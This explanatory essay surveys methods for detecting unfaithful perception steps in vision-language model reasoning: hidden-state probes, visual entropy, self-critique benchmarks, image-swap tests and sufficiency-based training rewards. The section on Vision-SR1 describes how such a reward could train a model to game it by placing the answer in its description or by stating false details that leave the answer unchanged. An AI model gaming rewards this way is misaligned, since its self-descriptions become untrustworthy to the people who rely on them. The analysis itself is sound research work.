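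A team that wants a small verifier for visual faithfulness could pay people to label perception steps directly. For VisualProcessBench, 13 people labelled 26,950 steps in three days at about $37 per person per day, according to Wang, Gao and colleagues. That is roughly $1,440, or 5 cents per step. Even at ten times that wage, 25,000 labels would cost about $13,000, less than a quarter of the $56,000 that a strong closed judge would cost across ten training runs. If the images and reasoning chains came from the team's own generator, the labels would also match the setting in which the verifier will be used.

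## Can the reasoning model check itself?

The generator has already processed the image, so a check that uses only the generator would incur no provider fees and send no images elsewhere. Such a check could either read the generator's internal signals or prompt the generator to assess its own steps. Reading internal signals requires access to the model's parameters, so it works only with open-weight generators, but these include all four that Uppaal and colleagues tested.

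### Detectors that read hidden states

For each token, every layer of a VLM computes a list of numbers called the *hidden state*. If these numbers differ systematically between true and false descriptions, a small classifier can learn the difference. The simplest is a *linear probe*. It multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a list of learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and turns the result into a score between 0 and 1:

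$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains such probes on every layer of text-only models. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Low accuracy may mean that the information is missing or that it is in a form a linear formula can't extract.

Uppaal and colleagues tested three detectors of this general type on ThinkLite-VL:

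- SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023, trains a small neural network on labelled hidden states. It can learn more complicated patterns than a linear probe.
- HaloScope, by Du, Xiao and Li (2024), starts without labels. It collects hidden states from many outputs and finds the few directions $v_j$ in which they vary most. Each output gets the score $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j (h\cdot v_j)^2$, where $\sigma_j$ measures how strong the variation is. The method treats high scorers as probable hallucinations and trains a classifier on these provisional labels. If the outputs differ mainly in topic, the labels will be poor.
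- Nearest-neighbour detection stores the hidden states of known examples and measures how far a new one is from the closest of them. In its usual form, a step far from all the faithful examples looks suspicious. But "there are five particles" and "there are six particles" may have very similar hidden states, although only one is true.

They also prompted the generator to assess its own steps. The table gives F1 scores against Claude 4 Sonnet's labels:

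| Detector | F1, faithful steps | F1, unfaithful steps |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 74.9 | 25.4 |
| HaloScope | 91.5 | 14.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 67.5 | 8.9 |
| Prompting the generator | 84.8 | 30.8 |

These scores are very low. ThinkLite-VL's UPR on the same benchmark was 13.4%. If the test steps had that error rate, a detector that flagged every step would score 23.6 on unfaithful steps, almost as high as SAPLMA. A detector that flagged nothing would score 92.8 on faithful steps, slightly higher than HaloScope.

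Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 of 97.8 on unfaithful steps measures agreement with a related model. It is also not quite comparable with HaloScope's score, because the two detectors' test data must have contained different shares of unfaithful steps. Each detector's F1 scores on the two classes limit that share to at most 17% for HaloScope and to between 38% and 40% for Claude. F1 on a class usually rises as the class becomes more common, which favours Claude here. This explains little of the gap, though, since Claude would still have scored at least about 92 if 13.4% of steps had been unfaithful.

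### Too few examples, and only early ones

The small detectors had little training data. Uppaal and colleagues held out 500 chains for tuning and used only the first two sentences of each, which gives at most 1,000 steps. At an error rate of 13.4%, no more than about 134 would be unfaithful, and probably fewer, since some of the sentences are reasoning steps. A linear probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has 3,584 weights, so it can easily fit such a small sample by chance.

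The imbalance between faithful and unfaithful steps makes this worse, because a classifier can be right about 87% of the time by labeling every step faithful, and ordinary training does little to improve on that. Developers can weight errors on unfaithful steps more heavily, but that doesn't add examples of them.

More data would be cheap, though. At this error rate, collecting 1,000 unfaithful steps takes about 7,500 perception steps, or 2,300 chains. A judge could label those chains for about $16, at $0.007 per chain, the price of a verdict in the earlier cost example. The detector would reproduce the judge's mistakes, but sample size would no longer limit the experiment.

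Uppaal and colleagues found a second problem. When they trained a linear probe on the first two steps and tested it on later ones, its AUROC fell by about 10 points. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random unfaithful step higher than a random faithful one, so 50% is chance. The researchers attribute the fall to *context drift*, in which the generator encodes faithfulness differently as the chain grows.

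Part of the drift may come from how a detector summarises a step. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that adding up the hidden states of all tokens so far makes later steps hard to tell apart. If the steps are equally long, the second makes up half of the total so far, and the tenth only a tenth. A detector can avoid this by using only the current step's tokens, although those tokens still depend on everything before them.

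*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) links unfaithful reasoning about differences between images to a decline in the generator's attention to the image and shifts in its internal representations along the reasoning chain. *Attention* is the set of weights that determine how much each new token draws on earlier ones, including those that represent the image.

Training and testing a probe on later steps would show whether drift is the problem. If that probe did well, the early probe had learned the wrong pattern for later steps. If it did badly, later errors may be harder to detect. Uppaal and colleagues did not have enough long chains to run this test.

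### Stronger internal signals

The probe was tested on only one 7-billion-parameter generator, with perhaps a hundred unfaithful training examples, which is too little evidence to conclude that internal detectors must fail. *FaithSCAN* (2026) reports a more optimistic result for visual question answering. It trains a small detector on a VLM's frozen internal states, combining uncertainty from word choice, image processing and the interaction between the two. It concludes that these states already encode many hallucinations during generation, and that detection works without repeated sampling or an external verifier. A team would still need to test the detector on its own generator, because the most useful signal varies with the model and the kind of hallucination, and on the later steps of chains, where the probe's accuracy dropped.

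*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) uses a signal that needs no trained classifier. Ma, Suo and colleagues first divided reasoning chains from R1-Onevision-7B into normal segments and "divergent" ones, in which the model follows associations. GPT-5 proposed the labels and three people checked them. Hallucinations were about five times as frequent in the divergent segments as in the normal ones.

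To find those segments automatically, they calculate the *visual entropy* of each word:

$$E = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $m$ is the number of image tokens, and $p_i$ is the probability of the word when the model decodes image token $i$ as if it were text. Entropy is low when support for a word is concentrated in a few image tokens. For example, if ten of 1,000 image tokens support the word equally and the others not at all, the entropy is log 10 / log 1000, or 0.33. If all 1,000 support it equally, the entropy is 1. These values are correct only if the $p_i$ are first rescaled to add up to 1, which the published formula omits. Without rescaling, a word with almost no support anywhere would get an entropy near 0 and look reliable.

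Visual entropy separated the two kinds of segment with a pseudo-R² above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). The method lowers the probability of words with high entropy. With the model GRIT-3B, this reduced the share of image descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 23.8% to 16.0%. The extra computing time is negligible because the model can calculate the image probabilities once, before it starts writing.

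But entropy only identifies a type of step that is more likely to be wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 steps are divergent, and 25% of these are wrong, compared with 5% of the other 800. A detector that flags every divergent step catches 50 of the 90 errors but also flags 150 correct steps. Its F1 is 34, hardly better than prompting. That may be good enough for adjusting word choice as the model writes, but not for calculating a UPR.

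The reasoning model's internal signals can also help separate perception steps from reasoning steps, a task the judge normally does. *PDCR*, a method for training VLMs without a separate reward model, compares how probable a step is given the real image and given a blank white one. A large difference suggests that the step depends on the image. This method matched GPT-5's labels for about 76% of steps, compared with 66% when the image was rotated instead of blanked. An error rate of about one label in four is too high for counting perception steps, but the comparison needs no second model.

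### Asking the generator

In the other approach, the generator reads its own chain and reports the first unfaithful sentence. Uppaal and colleagues tried this in their repair loop, using ThinkLite-VL as both generator and detector. On MMVP, UPR fell only from 8.4% to 6.5%, and accuracy fell from 35.0% to 33.3% (from 105 correct answers to 100).

Both changes could be due to chance. With roughly 1,000 perception steps per run, the fall in UPR has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, and a difference of five answers out of 300 is well within normal variation. UPR also remains much higher than with either of the large detectors, which brought it down to about 2%.

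ThinkLite-VL rewrote the flagged sentences in all of these runs, so the difference comes from the flags. It could often write an acceptable sentence once a better model had flagged the error, but it rarely detected the error on its own.

The model misses errors partly because its claim and its check depend on the same visual features. A VLM converts the picture into a fixed set of image tokens before it writes anything. In models like Qwen2.5-VL, each token can draw only on those that come before it, so when the image comes first, no later text can change how the model represents it. If two overlapping particles look like one in that representation, the model still has only the merged particle to work from when it checks its claim. It can attend to other parts of the image, but it can't recover a detail that its image encoder lost.

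A second obstacle is that the reasoning chain already contains the claim being checked. A model that rereads its own chain may rely on that claim more than on the image, as judges sometimes did in tests by Park and colleagues.

### Human and model critiques

An older benchmark, *VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), had already shown a gap between correcting an error and finding it. It gave 24 VLMs questions with reasoning chains of up to five steps. The models had to label each step as correct or incorrect, explain each error, and judge the final answer. In a second task, they revised the answer using either their own critique or one written by a person.

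The critique score is the geometric mean of the F1 scores for answers, steps and explanations. The correction gain is the share of wrong answers the model corrects minus the share of right answers it makes wrong, in percentage points.

| Model | Critique score | Gain with human critique | Gain with own critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 76.2 | 28.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.3 | 73.7 | 25.6 |
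| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 42.6 | 58.9 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 37.4 | 31.5 | −2.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 21.7 | 50.8 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 11.4 | 34.8 | −11.7 |

People scored 86.5 on a sample of the critique task. Their critiques helped much more than the models' own, partly because they explained the mistakes. For example, a note that the chart shows 40, not 60, locates the error and gives the correct value, so a model would gain less from a critique that only flagged the error.

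Even a positive gain doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. The benchmark contains 502 wrong answers and 1,143 right ones. A model that fixed 40% of the wrong answers and spoiled 20% of the right ones would have a gain of 20, but it would fix 201 answers and spoil 229. Self-checking perception steps has the same problem, because most of them are already true.

The models were worse at criticising perception than reasoning, while people were slightly better at criticising perception. The models also tended to accept what they were given, and LLaVA-v1.6-34B marked only 5.7% of its inputs as incorrect. Most models below 70 billion parameters did worse than random guessing when they labelled steps or answers, which fits the poor results of ThinkLite-VL. Those models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer small models may do better. The reasoning chains came from seven models, so most of the critics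 were judging another model's errors, and a model may find fewer errors when it checks its own reasoning.

Wu and colleagues improved the critiques with LookBack, in which the model turns each claim in the chain into a question, answers it from the image, and compares the answer with the claim. On perception tasks, the critique score rose from 15.0 to 37.2 for InternVL2-26B and from 46.8 to 54.2 for GPT-4o. LookBack helps when the model can detect the detail but would otherwise rely on the text. It needs extra calls for every claim.

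### Whether models look again

Many reasoning models write phrases such as "let me check the figure again" without any prompting. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether the phrase is followed by a real second look. They built 800 pairs of similar images that lead to different answers to the same question. The test has three steps:

1. The model reasons about the first image.
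2. The researchers replace that image with the second one and add a sentence like "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's own reasoning.
3. The model continues from there. If it looks again, it should notice that the picture contradicts what it wrote and give the answer for the new image.

In another version, the sentence comes from the user as a separate request, after the model has finished its reasoning.

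| Model | Normal accuracy | After the model's own sentence | After a user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

(The paper's tables disagree on which image the normal accuracy refers to, but it differs by at most 6.3 points between the two.)

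The largest model usually kept to its old reasoning when the sentence was part of its own text, but recovered almost fully when a user asked. The loss was greater for the "Thinking" versions, which developers train to write long chains of reasoning, and it grew as the researchers kept more of the earlier reasoning. Shi and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly three times as vulnerable, which holds for the three largest Qwen3-VL pairs, but the ratio was lower elsewhere. OpenVLThinker, one of the generators in the visual-faithfulness study, lost 21.8 points, while the Qwen model it was trained from lost 19.3.

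The results don't depend on the inserted sentence. The models wrote similar phrases themselves in 87% to 97% of chains, and swapping the image at those points gave about the same accuracy or lower. Attention may explain the results, since a user's request raised attention to the image about twice as much as the model's own sentence did. When the researchers doubled the attention weights on the image during the continuation, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8%.

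In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in ordinary chains. They divided each chain into ten equal parts and used GPT-4.1 to mark where the model reconsidered the image or its own logic. Doubts about logic were most common in the middle, while doubts about the image became steadily rarer as the chain went on. When the researchers covered important parts of the image, the models expressed more doubt but still rarely declined to answer.

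A team that wants a generator to check itself should therefore send a separate request rather than rely on phrases within the chain. This only partly solves the problem, because in an ordinary chain the model sees the same image that it misread before, whereas in the swap test the new image contains correct information that it can read. ThinkLite-VL's self-check used a separate prompt and still achieved little, either because the model's visual features were wrong or because the small model couldn't follow the long instructions.

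Training may improve a model's ability to recheck the image. *Reflect to Inform* (2026) trains a model to write a reflection passage in which it re-examines the image. Attention to the image normally fades as the reasoning gets longer, but it rises sharply during this passage. More attention makes a correction possible but doesn't guarantee that the model reads the detail correctly.

### Sampling several answers

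A different kind of self-check looks for disagreement. Uppaal and colleagues cite work by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) for the observation that a model's outputs often vary more when it hallucinates. To use this, software turns a claim into a question, such as "how many particles are in solution B?", and has the generator answer it several times with some randomness. It groups answers that mean the same and calculates the *semantic entropy*:

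$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If eight of ten answers are "five" and two are "six", the entropy is 0.50. An even split gives 0.69, and complete agreement gives 0.

Generating ten answers for each of three claims, at about 20 tokens per answer, takes 600 tokens, which is three or four times the length of the average chain. This could still be cheaper than using a large judge for a team with spare computing capacity, because the generator needs to process the image only once and there are no provider fees. Longer answers require an extra step to decide which ones mean the same thing.

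Sampling can't detect an error that the generator repeats every time. If the image encoder has merged two particles, all ten answers may be "five", and the resulting entropy of 0 makes the false claim look safe. If 60 of 100 false claims are stable in this way, sampling can catch at most 40, however many answers the team collects. It also raises false alarms when a claim is true but the detail is hard to see. Uppaal and colleagues did not include a sampling method in their comparison, so there is no F1 score to compare with those of the other methods.

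### Rewarding a sufficient description

Training can use the generator's own answers as feedback on its perception. In *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a description of the image, then its reasoning, then an answer. In a second pass, the same model receives the question and the description but not the image. The description earns a reward of 1 if the model still reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. Both passes also earn a small reward for correct formatting.

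The training algorithm, a version of GRPO, compares each reward with its own average, so a response with a good description and a wrong final answer can still get credit for the description. The training set has about 47,000 questions from 24 datasets, all with known answers.

No other model has to run during training. In Li and colleagues' example, 20 training steps for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight processors took about 13 hours, 24% more than the 10.5 hours for ordinary GRPO, although they give the overhead as 10–15% in one place and roughly 20% in another. They estimate that an external closed judge would more than double the training time because the provider limits the rate of requests.

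They call a description that passes the test "faithful", but the test measures whether it is sufficient. Suppose solution A really has six particles and B has four, and the question is which has more:

| Description | True? | Likely reward |
|---|---|---|
| A has six particles and B has four | Yes | 1 |
| A has five particles and B has four | No | 1 |
| A has six particles | Yes, but incomplete | 0, unless the model guesses |
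| The correct answer is A | Describes nothing | 1 |

Unlike UPR, the reward penalises leaving out a necessary detail. But it doesn't penalise false details that don't change the answer, and it could train the model to put the answer in the description. With four options, guessing earns the reward a quarter of the time even when the description is useless.

Later tests show that Vision-SR1 still has plenty of room for improvement. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) uses it as a baseline on seven visual benchmarks, where it averaged 47.9% in one set of runs and 58.2% in another. Even in the better set, it scored only 29.1% on PerceptionBench. Adding the paper's own method raised one of the averages by 2.1 points.

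*PDCR* uses the same training questions but rewards each step according to how much it changes the model's confidence in the known correct answer. If that answer's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the gain is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The method then scales the rewards for perception and reasoning steps separately, using the comparison with a blank image to tell them apart. With Qwen3-VL-8B, it averaged 59.1% accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for ordinary GRPO. The gain on HallusionBench was 0.4 points. Gains this small could be due to chance. A false step can also earn a reward if it makes the correct answer more likely.

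*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) describes PAPO, which trains the model to respond differently when parts of the image are hidden. This discourages the model from ignoring the image, but it can still misread the image when it does use it.

All these methods change the generator, which then runs on its own. They may reduce the number of unfaithful steps, but they don't label the ones that remain, so measuring the new UPR still requires a judge or human annotators.
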